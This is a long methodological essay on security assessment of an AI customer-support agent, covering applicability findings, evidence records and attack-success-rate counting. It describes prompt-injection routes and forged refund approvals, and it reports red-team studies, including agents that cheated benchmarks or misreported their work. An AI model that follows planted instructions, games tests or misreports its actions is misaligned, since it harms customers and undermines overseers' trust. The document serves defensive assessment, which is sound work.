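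Under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard for organisations that handle card data, assessors give each requirement one of four findings: in place, not in place, not applicable or not tested. The *PCI DSS v4.0 Report on Compliance Template*, published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, requires an assessor who chooses "not applicable" to describe the testing that confirmed it. For example, if a company says it uses no wireless technology, the assessor first confirms that no wireless equipment is in, or connected to, the systems that hold card data. An assessor who chooses "not tested" gives no opinion on whether the requirement applies.

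Many requirements have several parts, and a requirement applies if any of its parts applies. If the assessor leaves any part untested, the whole requirement counts as "not tested" and the assessment as partial. PCI SSC's *Can a partial PCI DSS assessment be documented* adds that the assessor must list what was and wasn't tested in the full report and in the attestation that summarises it.

Organisations can misuse "not tested" too. In *The New Approach To Reporting*, a set of PCI SSC slides, Cumberland and Holloway warn against using it for requirements that an organisation fails to meet or is still working to meet. Suppose the shop knows that its order lookup can leak addresses and asks the assessors to skip that test until the repair is ready. "Not tested" would be literally true but would hide a known weakness.

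A risk doesn't become inapplicable because a client asks the assessor to leave it out. Payment brands and acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants) sometimes tell an assessor to leave out requirements. PCI SSC's *What is the role of compliance-accepting entities and assessors* requires the assessor to mark those requirements "not tested". Someone assessing an AI agent can do the same, recording "not tested" as the result and the scope agreement as the reason.

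PCI SSC's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allowed a merchant and its assessor to agree between themselves to use a shorter self-assessment questionnaire as a guide to which requirements applied. PCI SSC's *Can SAQ eligibility criteria be used as a guide for determining applicability* now allows this only if the organisation that accepts the report, such as the acquirer, has explicitly agreed. According to PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026), published in August, feedback had suggested that people might misread the earlier version. The new rule seems right for AI agents too, because the merchant and the assessor it pays both save work when the list of requirements gets shorter, while the people who rely on the report bear the risk of wrongly excluding a requirement.

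US federal agencies start with a ready-made set of controls, called a baseline, and tailor it to each system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) tells them to account for every control, record why they removed any, and have responsible officials approve the decision. Controls for a specific technology apply only where the system uses or needs that technology. NIST also lets agencies weigh cost and schedule, and replace an expensive control with another that protects about as well. An agent that wasn't tested for a risk because of cost may still be vulnerable to it.

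When a supplier runs a control, NIST leaves the owner of each system to judge whether the control protects that system well enough. PCI SSC has assessors check that the contract makes the supplier responsible for the work and that the supplier's own attestation covers the services in use. The attestation from the shop's model provider might cover its data centres but not the model's resistance to forged instructions. It would then be wrong to mark prompt injection as "handled by a supplier".

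### What a sound finding contains

A finding of "not applicable" should state which precondition for the risk the agent lacks, with proof that it is missing. It should also record who made the decision and what change would require reassessing the risk. For the support agent, inter-agent communication (ASI07) and code execution (ASI05) both look inapplicable.

| Part of the finding | Inter-agent communication (ASI07) | Code execution (ASI05) |
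|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Another agent that can send this one messages or write to data it reads | Anything that runs text the model produces |
| Proof | The live tool list has no messaging tool, and no other agent has an account that can write to order records | The live tool list has no code tool, the lookup accepts only an order number, and a harmless formula in a reply arrives as plain text |
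| Who decided | The assessor and the shop's owner of the agent, by name, with the date | The same two people |
| What reopens it | A new messaging tool, or write access for any other agent | A new tool, or a change in how the software handles the model's output |

The proof has to go a little beyond the shop's own statement that its support agent "works with no other agent." Aikido, a security vendor, includes shared memory among the channels that agents use to exchange messages. If a warehouse agent wrote delivery updates into the order records, it would be communicating with the support agent even though neither had a messaging tool. A customer's AI assistant might also email the shop, but the support agent would receive the message as ordinary customer email, so the tests for goal hijack by email already cover that route.

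Before judging code execution not applicable, assessors also need to check the software behind the agent's tools. An agent with no code tool could still cause code to run if its order-lookup software pasted the model's text straight into a database command. The assessors can read that part of the software, then send it a harmless malformed order number and confirm that it rejects the input.

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) could still apply to the agent if it retrieves from document stores. The agent keeps nothing between conversations, which rules out planted memories. But Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also includes false knowledge planted in the document stores an agent retrieves from, which can have effects across sessions.

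The shop's order database can serve as the agent's memory even though the model itself keeps no information between conversations, because the database stores delivery notes that the agent may not read until weeks later. Under PCI SSC's rule for requirements with several parts, a row can't be marked "not applicable" if any part applies. ASI06 should therefore be marked "not tested" until somebody plants a harmless test instruction in a delivery note and has the agent open the order in a later conversation.

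A hostile delivery note probably belongs under both goal hijack, as indirect prompt injection, and ASI06. The assessors can run one set of cases and cite it in both rows. Marking ASI06 "not applicable" because another row covers it is risky, since the tests in that row may all finish within a minute.

Cascading failures (ASI08) are harder to classify. The shop has no network of agents for an error to spread through, but a wrong refund could still pass from the agent to the payment software and then into the accounts. A cautious team would keep the row and test that chain.

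### When a new feature reopens the question

Suppose the shop now lets the agent keep a short summary of each customer's past conversations, so people don't have to repeat themselves. The change affects more than the memory row.

| Finding before the change | After the change |
|---|---|
| Planted memories (part of ASI06): not applicable | Lapses, because the agent now has somewhere to store them |
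| Inter-agent communication (ASI07): not applicable | Stands if only this agent can write to the summaries, and lapses if another agent shares them |
| Code execution (ASI05): not applicable | Needs a fresh check, because the feature brings new software and perhaps new tools |
| Goal hijack by email (ASI01): tested with no success | The old results cover only harm within one conversation |
| False refunds: accepted | The shop has to decide again, because one planted rule could now lead to a series of refunds |

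The last row is easy to miss. The shop accepted the risk of false refunds when an attacker had to fool the agent again for each one. If a false refund rule can persist in a summary, fooling the agent once may lead to a false refund on every later order. The 100-dollar cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds.

The feature also creates a new way to leak data, since the software might load one customer's summary into another customer's conversation. Aikido lists this kind of leak under ASI06.

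A lapsed finding becomes "not tested" until someone retests the agent. This works only if the reopening condition is an event that somebody will notice. "If the architecture changes significantly" is open to argument, and the engineer who adds the summaries may consider them a small convenience. "If the agent can write to any store that it later reads" is much harder to overlook. The shop could also have a program compare the live tool list and permissions with the recorded ones every night.

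Some exclusions can have an expiry date instead. PCI SSC treats a requirement as not applicable until its effective date, after which the ordinary rules apply. If the shop plans to launch the summaries in March, the not-applicable finding for planted memories can expire on launch day.

### How exclusions move a score

Suppose the assessors give the shop one result for each of OWASP's ten risks. Six passed, one failed, one is untested (ASI06) and two are not applicable (ASI05 and ASI07). The pass rate depends on which rows they count:

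- All ten risks: 6 / 10 = 60%
- The eight that apply: 6 / 8 = 75%
- The seven that they tested: 6 / 7 = 86%

Someone could report any of these figures honestly. The 60% figure counts the two inapplicable risks as failures, which is unfair to a simple agent. The 86% figure leaves out the untested risk, so a team could raise its score by skipping any test it expected to fail.

Reporting a range avoids both problems. The assessors keep the eight risks that apply and calculate the score twice. The agent passes 6 of 8 (75%) if the untested risk is counted as a failure, and 7 of 8 (87.5%) if it is counted as a pass. In general, with *n* applicable risks, of which *p* passed and *u* are untested, the score lies between *p*/*n* and (*p* + *u*)/*n*. The width of the range is *u*/*n*, so each untested risk here widens it by 12.5 percentage points. AgentStripes, a scheme that records which risks apply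 to an agent, also gives its scores with two bounds.

Some schemes use only the lower figure. The first version of PCI SSC's report form for 3-D Secure, which checks a cardholder's identity in online payments, had no "not tested" option. Assessors had to mark untested requirements "not in place", which made the overall result "not compliant". This rule is safe for deciding whether to approve a system, but it hides whether a requirement failed its test or was never tested.

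The range still depends on the exclusions. If the team relabelled ASI06 as "not applicable", seven risks would remain and the score would be 86%, with no range. If it then excluded the failed risk too, the agent would score 6 out of 6. Neither change would make the agent safer. A reader who distrusted the two original exclusions could count those two risks as untested, which would give a range from 60% to 90%. The report should therefore print the counts beside the percentage.

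Scores that add up risk instead of passes have the same weakness. *AIRQ*, a scoring scheme from the security vendor Adversa AI, combines ten weighted factors into an attack-surface score from 1 to 10 and counts a factor that doesn't apply as zero. Memory has a weight of 10%. Wrongly marking it "not applicable" when its exposure should have scored 3 out of 4 would lower the weighted score by 0.6 points, before any adjustment for published attacks.

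Adversa AI limits how far exclusions can lower an agent's score. An agent that reads outsiders' text, can see private data and can send data out scores at least 4.8, whatever its other factors. The support agent does all three, so its score can't fall below 4.8, however many risks are excluded.

### Whether the proof is worth the effort

Proving every exclusion takes time, and a critic might say assessors should spend that time attacking the agent. The card industry offers some support for this. GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* reports that many merchants and assessors had relied on the old rule to shorten their lists, which cut work and cost. The firm expects that merchants without their acquirer's approval will now need more time to check whether individual requirements apply. The list of exclusions could be long for an agent assessed against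 every technique in MITRE ATLAS.

One check often settles whether several risks apply. In PCI SSC's wireless example, a single confirmation that a company uses no wireless technology covers five requirements. At the shop, reviewing the live tool list provides much of the proof for both ASI05 and ASI07, and checking who can write to the order database takes a few more minutes. These checks take far less work than building attack cases, and they sometimes reveal a tool that everyone had forgotten.

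The objection is stronger when proof is hard to obtain, for example when a supplier won't reveal how its software handles the model's output. The assessors can then stop investigating, record the risk as "not tested", give the reason and widen the range.

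## What evidence an assessment must record

The rows that the assessors did test need evidence too. A reader who sees only "goal hijack: 40 cases, no success" has to trust the team that wrote it. A proper record includes the agent's configuration, so that another assessor can see what the team tested, and a log of what the agent did and what changed as a result, so that they can check the verdict on each attempt. To repeat the test, they also need the attack itself and the state of the shop's systems when the test began.

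### One attempt, field by field

Suppose the shop's assessors return to one of the empty cells in their coverage table, privilege abuse through a delivery note. They plant hostile text in a test order's delivery note and make 20 attempts. In two of them, the agent's reply contains the address of another customer, whom the assessors invented for the test. This is their record of one of those two.

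| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | The provider's release of 14 October 2026, through the provider's own interface, on 2 December 2026 at 10:14 UTC | Is the shop still using the model that the team tested? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort, as in production | Could different settings explain a different result? |
| System instructions | Version 12, full text attached | Did a later rewording of the privacy rule help? |
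| Tools and permissions | Reply to the sender, read any order, refund up to 100 dollars | Has the agent gained or lost any powers since? |
| Filters | Email filter 3.2, switched on, does not scan order records | Did the filter ever see this attack? |
| Software version | Commit a41f09c of the shop's agent software | Has the code around the model changed? |
| Case and attack | Case PA-16, attack N-03, text in a restricted store | Did the retest use the same attack or a new one? |
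| Attempts | Number 7 of 20, each from a fresh copy of the order database, no crashes | How often does this happen? |
| Action trace | Opened the sender's order, opened a stranger's order, sent a reply (full text of each step attached) | Where could the shop have stopped the attack? |
| System state afterwards | The stranger's address is in the outbox, the payment log shows no refund, the orders are unchanged | Did the harm really happen? |
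| Judge | Address-search program 1.3, with one person confirming | Would another judge agree? |
| Cost | 4 cents of model use, plus six staff hours to develop the attack | How hard did the team try, and what would a repeat cost? |
| Assessor | Two named people from an outside firm that the shop pays | Who can explain the record, and what is their interest? |

Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A commit identifies one exact state of a program's code. Even with all of these fixed, a second assessor shouldn't expect the same reply. According to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, outputs vary even at a temperature of zero. One cause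 is how providers batch requests. The second assessor can instead repeat the procedure and compare how often the attack works.

An assessment should record the results for each test case as well as the total number of attempts and successes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same few tasks every time, which gives engineers something to investigate, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. If the shop's 15 email cases for privilege abuse also had 20 attempts each, the total would be 2 leaks in 320 attempts. Only the results for each case would show that both leaks came through the delivery note.

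### A platform that did not record its models

The most basic field, a list of the secrets the target holds, is easy to leave out. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that pits an attacking program against a defending one. The target is a chatbot that runs on a language model and holds invented secrets. Assessors can check anything the chatbot reveals against the list of those secrets to tell a real leak from one the model made up. The shop's assessors planted an invented customer's address so that they could make the same check.

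Shen and colleagues tested four targets, each on a different model, in runs of 30 rounds. Their platform did not record which model served which target, so they worked it out afterwards from the request log of a proxy, a relay program that all model calls had passed through. For each run, they searched the log entries from the exact period of the run for a model that received almost exactly one call per round and wasn't already acting as attacker, defender or judge.

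Shen and colleagues identified Target 1 as GPT-4o and Target 4 as Ministral 3B, and more than one run confirmed each. They had only one run each to identify Target 2 as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Target 3 as Gemma 3 27B, and they describe that evidence as weaker. They don't name the judge's model because no run file recorded it.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, the choice of target model affected the results more than anything else they varied. Against the weakest defence, the attacker succeeded in 70% of rounds when the target was Ministral 3B and in none when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the proxy's log, nobody could have identified which models had produced those results. Shen and colleagues disclosed the problem and released the evidence they used to identify the models. A shop that deletes its request logs every month couldn't provide that evidence for a test from last year.

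ACEA also supports adding a field that records what stopped each failed attack. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence scored a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target model refused all 30 attacks on its own. The platform therefore records whether the defence blocked the incoming attack, the defence altered the reply, the target refused on its own, or the attack succeeded. The shop's filter, model or payment software might stop an attack. If the record shows that the model stopped every attack, the shop knows its protection depends on a part the provider can replace.

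### When the name stays and the model changes

Shen and colleagues would not have needed this investigation if the model's name had been recorded, but the same name can refer to different models over time. Providers commonly offer a dated name for each release and an alias, a general name that points to their newest release. If the shop's software requests the alias, it may get a different model the day after the assessment. The record should give the dated name and state whether the live agent uses that name or the alias.

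A model can still vary under the same dated name. The International Network warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One company may accept shorter texts than another, or it may quantise the model, storing its internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Software bugs and changed settings can also degrade a model. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) lists silent changes by providers among the new kinds of failure that agents bring.

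The International Network advises evaluators to run a few test items first, compare the results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This check should catch a badly broken model, but it will probably miss one that handles ordinary tasks as well as before while following forged instructions more often.

A more sensitive check compares the model with its own past answers. It needs no access to the model's internals:

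1. On the day of the assessment, choose a short, harmless prompt with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a one-word name for a cat. Send it 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and record the settings.
2. Count the answers. Suppose the model suggests Luna 92 times, Milo 61 times and other names 47 times.
3. Some months later, send the same prompt 200 times with the same settings. Now the counts are 58, 74 and 68.
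4. Find the answer whose share changed most. Luna fell from 46% to 29%, a gap of 17 percentage points.
5. Put all 400 answers together, deal them at random into two groups of 200 and measure the largest gap again. Repeat this 1,000 times. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so their gaps show how large a difference chance can produce.
6. Compare the real gap with the shuffled ones. With these counts, a gap of 17 points or more turns up in roughly one shuffle in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

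This is called a permutation test. If *b* of *m* shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1), here about 2/1,001, or 0.002. In practice, assessors would use several prompts, some close to the shop's own work, and set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. A shop that ran one test every night and treated any p-value below 0.01 as an alarm would get three or four false alarms a year.

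A real alarm means that the model, its settings or something in front of it has changed, so the old attack results may describe a model that the shop no longer uses. It doesn't mean that the agent has become less secure, because prompts about cat names have little to do with forged refunds. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider may have changed something that the prompts don't touch, or may be sending only some requests to the new version.

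### Four kinds of proof

After recording the configuration, the assessors have to show what happened. They can use the agent's own account, its tool logs, the operating system's records and the final state of the shop's systems.

| Proof | What it shows | What it can miss | In attempt 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent told the customer | Actions it left out, and actions it claimed but never took | The reply contains the stranger's address |
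| Tool logs | Which tools the agent called, and with what inputs | Whether a call had any effect, and anything a tool did on the side | Two order lookups, one of them for a stranger's order |
| Operating-system records | Which files and network addresses the programs used | The meaning of the text that passed through | The lookup program contacted only the order database |
| Final state | What changed | How the change came about, and any reading of data that changed nothing | The reply is in the outbox |

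*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) presents VERA, a testing system that ranks the kinds of evidence it uses. Each VERA case has a harmful goal, a scripted starting state and a small program that checks whether the agent reached the goal. The program uses the final state if it can, and otherwise the tool logs. It uses the agent's reply only when the reply itself would be the harm, as with a leaked password. Feng and colleagues put the reply last because agents can misreport what they did, and the tool logs second because a call may have had no effect.

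For each run, VERA keeps the attack plan, the tool log, the conversation and the program that produced the verdict. The log records both what each service returned and what the agent received, because the attacker may have altered the result before it reached the agent. The shop's assessors would need both versions if they simulated a hostile order record by changing the data in transit.

Feng and colleagues tested four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, on cases drawn from 1,600 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled only the user's messages, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter tool results. The attacking program had up to ten turns to revise its approach, which helps explain the high rates.

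The study supports the ranking only indirectly, because Feng and colleagues did not compare VERA's verdicts with those of a system that trusted the agents' replies. They attribute the agents' pass rate of only 70.5% on ordinary tasks to strict checks of the final state, but acknowledge that faulty checking programs could also lower it.

VERA also guards only against false reports of success. The checking program must confirm any success the attacking program reports, but VERA records a reported failure without checking it. An attack that worked but that the attacking program failed to detect would count as a failure. So would a run that crashed, which makes an unstable agent look more secure. Feng and colleagues say that crashes partly explain the lower rate for one framework, OpenClaw. The shop's record therefore lists crashes separately.

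VERA's ranking leaves out operating-system records. Programs must call the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how much a log of these calls adds. They ran 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own isolated environment, and recorded about 3,500 kernel events per session. They also saved the application's records (the list of available tools, the user's request and the transcript). Some sessions contained one of 17 threats, such as a tampered tool that secretly copies passwords.

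Ten detectors then rated how suspicious each session was, using the application's records, the kernel's records, or both. Each score below is the probability, averaged across the detectors, that a random malicious session is rated more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
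| A tool copies passwords into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planted text redirects the agent to a false reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Planted text sways the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The transcript doesn't show the passwords being read or copied, so detection from the application's records was barely better than guessing. The false reference is the opposite case, since it changes only text and the programs behave normally. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on attack families missing from the training data, combining both kinds of record gave the best result for seven of the ten families, while kernel records alone did better for the other three.

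These scores may slightly overstate how well the records reveal attacks. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if a signature in the same records showed that the attack had taken effect, so an attack that left no signature could not be counted as missed. Interpreting kernel records also requires some knowledge of what is normal for the agent. One detector scored only 0.662 on a second agent because it had learned to rely on temporary files that the first agent always created.

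The shop can record kernel events for its own mail, lookup and payment software, but not on its model provider's computers. In the delivery-note case these records add almost nothing, because the outbox is enough to decide the verdict. They would be worth collecting if the shop bought a lookup tool from an outside supplier, because a tampered tool could send every order to a stranger while the agent's tool log contained only ordinary lookups.

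### Why a success flag needs a trace

Many automated tests record only whether a run succeeded, judged by whether some condition holds at the end. In late 2025, CAISI reviewed logs from its own tests of agents on hacking and programming tasks, using a language model to search the logs and people to confirm the results. The review found that some agents had met the success condition without doing the task.

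Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a system and find a secret string. GPT-5 solved exercises by looking up solutions published online in three instances, and o3 did so in one. Agents also found one string in a configuration file that the testers had left accessible. In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through a particular known vulnerability, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

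Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. For example, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. CAISI cautions that its search may have missed cases.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard and found a much larger gap. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 hacking exercises and had two language models examine the traces. The traces showed a real exploit behind 62% to 87% of the secret strings the agents recovered, depending on the benchmark. Counting only successes with an observed attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking.

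Some of the remaining successes were legitimate. In 127 cases, the string first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the agent had worked it out in 115 of these and remembered it from training in nine. Milner and colleagues also tried checking only the command that first revealed the string. This check flagged 28% of the successes with a demonstrated attack and 29% of those without one, so it did not distinguish the two groups. The same command can be legitimate analysis or a way to read an exposed answer, depending on what the agent did before it.

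They also stopped any attempt that used 3 dollars of model time and counted it as a failure. Readers need to know that limit before concluding that an exercise was beyond a model's ability, so any spending limit belongs in the record's cost field.

The shop's success flags can mislead in the same way. Suppose a test email complains about a damaged parcel and includes a forged approval, and the attack counts as successful if a refund appears in the payment log. If the shop's policy already allows refunds for damaged parcels, the agent may have ignored the forgery and followed the policy. The trace may show which policy the agent consulted, but a better check is to send the same email without the forged approval and see whether the refund still appears.

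The assessment must also record traces of failed attempts, to show that the hostile text reached the model. Reading every trace takes time. The median VERA run had 11 tool calls and about 155,000 input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and one run in twenty had 38 calls or more. The support agent's runs would be much shorter, but 16 cases with 20 attempts each still produce 320 traces. The assessors could read every successful attempt and a random sample of the failed ones, and use a program to scan the rest. The International Network wants human reviewers to check a sample of such a program's results, because automated judges make mistakes.

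Traces can also reveal problems that nobody planned to test for. The Princeton researchers audited transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and found that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The final accuracy scores did not show this.

### What the guidance asks for

AI 800-2, NIST's main document on the subject, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. CAISI released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It does not appear to be final, and the International Network's guide still cited the initial draft in July.

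Under the draft, as the Princeton researchers describe it in their comment, evaluators should document the test settings, including the number of trials per item, and track results over time. They should also consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make it a prerequisite for any meaningful evaluation of an agent's safety.

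The International Network's list is more specific. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run. These labels are useful in attack tests, where a team may try dozens of versions of an attack and readers need to know which attempts the final rate includes.

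However, the International Network's guide explicitly excludes red-team tests and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. An assessor who followed it exactly would leave out some of the most important fields in the support agent's record: the refund tool's limit, the filter's version, which attack was used and the contents of the outbox.

Assessors may also want to show how strong their evidence is. AgentStripes, which Naik and colleagues published in October, rates 40 capabilities of an agent, such as whether it protects secrets, from 0 to 3. It grades the evidence for each rating separately, on a scale that runs from documentation to independent testing. An agent can earn up to seven stripes overall, but no more than two unless actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.

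Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no definite level because the language models used as judges lacked the files they needed. When the judges assessed the same evidence a second time, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The selection of evidence apparently affected the levels more than the judges' inconsistency did. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have yet to validate the levels, so the stripes themselves don't deserve much weight.

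The shop's coverage table would still benefit from a separate column for the type of evidence behind each rating. Without one, the table might list both the refund cap and the email filter as working defences, even though the assessors have watched the payment software reject a 150-dollar refund, while the claim that the filter catches a certain trick may come only from its vendor's manual.

### What to keep back

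A complete record contains a working attack, so publishing all of it would be risky. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers. The department says the public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes may see more under suitable controls, and the system's owner may need the full findings to fix the weaknesses.

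For case PA-16, a public report could state that an instruction in a delivery note made the agent reveal an address in 2 of 20 attempts, and describe the configuration and the judge. It would leave out the text of the note, partly because publishing it could spoil later tests. ISED warns that public test material can end up in the training data of new models. A thief could still learn from the report where to look for the weakness, so the shop would be wise to restrict the lookup tool before anyone publishes it.

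Privacy also limits what assessors can disclose. Their test copy of the shop contains only invented customers, so its logs are fairly safe to share. Logs from the live agent contain real emails and addresses, and operating-system records can include passwords that someone typed into a command. Deleting all of this can destroy evidence. If every address in a log becomes "removed", a second assessor can't tell whether the agent revealed a stranger's address or repeated the customer's own. The shop can instead replace each real address with a consistent label, such as "address of customer B", and keep the list that matches labels to addresses private.

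Withholding attacks for security reasons can also hide poor work, because the public can't tell whether the attacks were varied or much alike. The team can at least report the number of distinct attacks, the time spent on them and a checksum of the file that contains them. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes it. Another assessor who later gets access under a confidentiality agreement can use the checksum to confirm that the file is the original, then run attack N-03 again.

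## What an attack success rate measures

In case PA-16, the delivery-note attack revealed a stranger's address in 2 of 20 attempts. An assessor could report an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% by counting successful attempts, or 100% by counting cases in which at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded, since this was the only case tested. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one the assessor calculated.

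### Three ways to count

Suppose the assessors run four cases against the support agent, with five attempts at each.

| Case | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in an email | Failed | Failed | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Instruction in a delivery note | Failed | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Forged change to the refund policy | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
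| Email asking for a stranger's address | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

These results give three different rates:

- ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, here 5/20 = 25%.
- ASR per case is the share of cases in which the attack works when the assessors try each case once. Using only the first attempts, it is 0/4 = 0%.
- ASR per case within *k* attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of *k* attempts works. With *k* = 5, it is 2/4 = 50%.

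If every case gets exactly one attempt, all three rates are the same. They can differ once assessors repeat cases, and the per-attempt rate can be skewed toward the cases tried most often. If a team tried one easy case 100 times and nine hard cases once each, the per-attempt rate would mostly reflect the easy case.

The best choice of *k* depends on how often a real attacker could try. Email is nearly free, so a dishonest customer could send the shop dozens of forged approvals. An attack through a delivery note requires paying for an order, but one order allows many attempts, because each new email asking where the parcel is makes the agent read the note again.

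There is a simple formula for the effect of repetition. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For PA-16, with *p* at 10%, this gives 65% within 10 attempts and 88% within 20.

Repeated runs of one case, each from a fresh copy of the shop, come close to meeting these conditions. Real attacks may not, because the shop might block a sender after two strange emails, or the attacker might learn from each reply and improve. The formula also gives wrong results when applied to an average over cases of very different difficulty, as an experiment by CAISI illustrates.

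### CAISI's hijacking experiment

CAISI described the experiment in NIST's *Technical Blog* in January 2025. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long been superseded, but the way the percentages change with the testing method is still instructive.

AgentDojo, the test framework CAISI used, comes from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task in the hostile text.

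CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding three kinds of harm that AgentDojo did not cover. In remote code execution, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address. In database exfiltration, it sends out user data in bulk, such as all of the user's cloud files. In automated phishing, it emails a link that an attacker could control to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI often succeeded in getting the agent to carry out each of these.

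The new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81% were developed using only the office workspace. They also succeeded in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

CAISI then looked at five malicious tasks separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor login code
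- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user would meet that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and sending a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

The formula predicts a much larger rise. With *p* = 57%, three attempts should give a 92% chance of at least one success, and the chance that all 25 attempts fail is less than one in a billion. The average can still be 57% after one attempt and only 80% after 25 if success rates differ between tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the five tasks succeed 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, an average of 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four are at or very near 100% and the last is still at 0%, so the average is 80%.

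When success rates differ between cases, putting the average rate into the formula generally gives too high an answer. Assessors should apply the formula to each case and then average the results. Better still, they can run the attempts and measure the result directly.

### More recent figures on repeated attempts

The same pattern appears with newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5, also now superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would predict 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The first prediction is fairly close, but the second is much too high because the formula doesn't account for a large group of cases in which attacks hardly ever succeed. Stopping at one attempt would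 have been at least as misleading, because a 4.7% success rate sounds close to safe.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measures how many attempts attackers need. In each of its 215 scenarios, an agent reads hostile text through services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A language model writes each attack and gets up to five attempts, revising the text after each failure. Across eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average. About 65% of them worked on the first attempt, and 82% within two. The average ranged from 1.07 attempts against Gemini 3 Flash to 2.41 against GPT-5.4.

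These averages leave out every scenario in which all five attempts failed, so an attacker can't use them to estimate how many attempts to expect against an agent chosen at random. They do suggest that when an attack succeeds within five attempts, it usually succeeds in the first few.

Dingeto and Leeney also separated the effect of repetition from the effect of revision, using 96 of the scenarios and one target model:

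| Method | Scenarios in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.2% |
| The same text, up to three attempts | 68.8% |
| Revised text, up to three attempts | 77.1% |

The formula would predict 91% for three attempts with the same text. Repetition added 13.6 percentage points and revision added another 8.3. The 95% interval for the gain from revision runs from −4 to +21 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

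The main attack success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those in which an attack had already fully or partly worked at least once against Claude Haiku 4.5. They accept that this makes the rates upper limits, so they rely on the models' ranking instead. But the selection probably affects the ranking too. Haiku is known to be weak in every scenario, which inflates its rate of 79.5% more than the other models' rates. The 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet may partly result from this selection.

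### The support agent's baseline

Suppose the shop's assessors fill the gaps in their coverage table and now have 200 different cases. They try each case once, and four attacks succeed, so the ASR is 4/200 = 2%. The shop will compare later results with this baseline.

Another 200 cases of the same kind would probably not produce exactly four successes. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from 2%. For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

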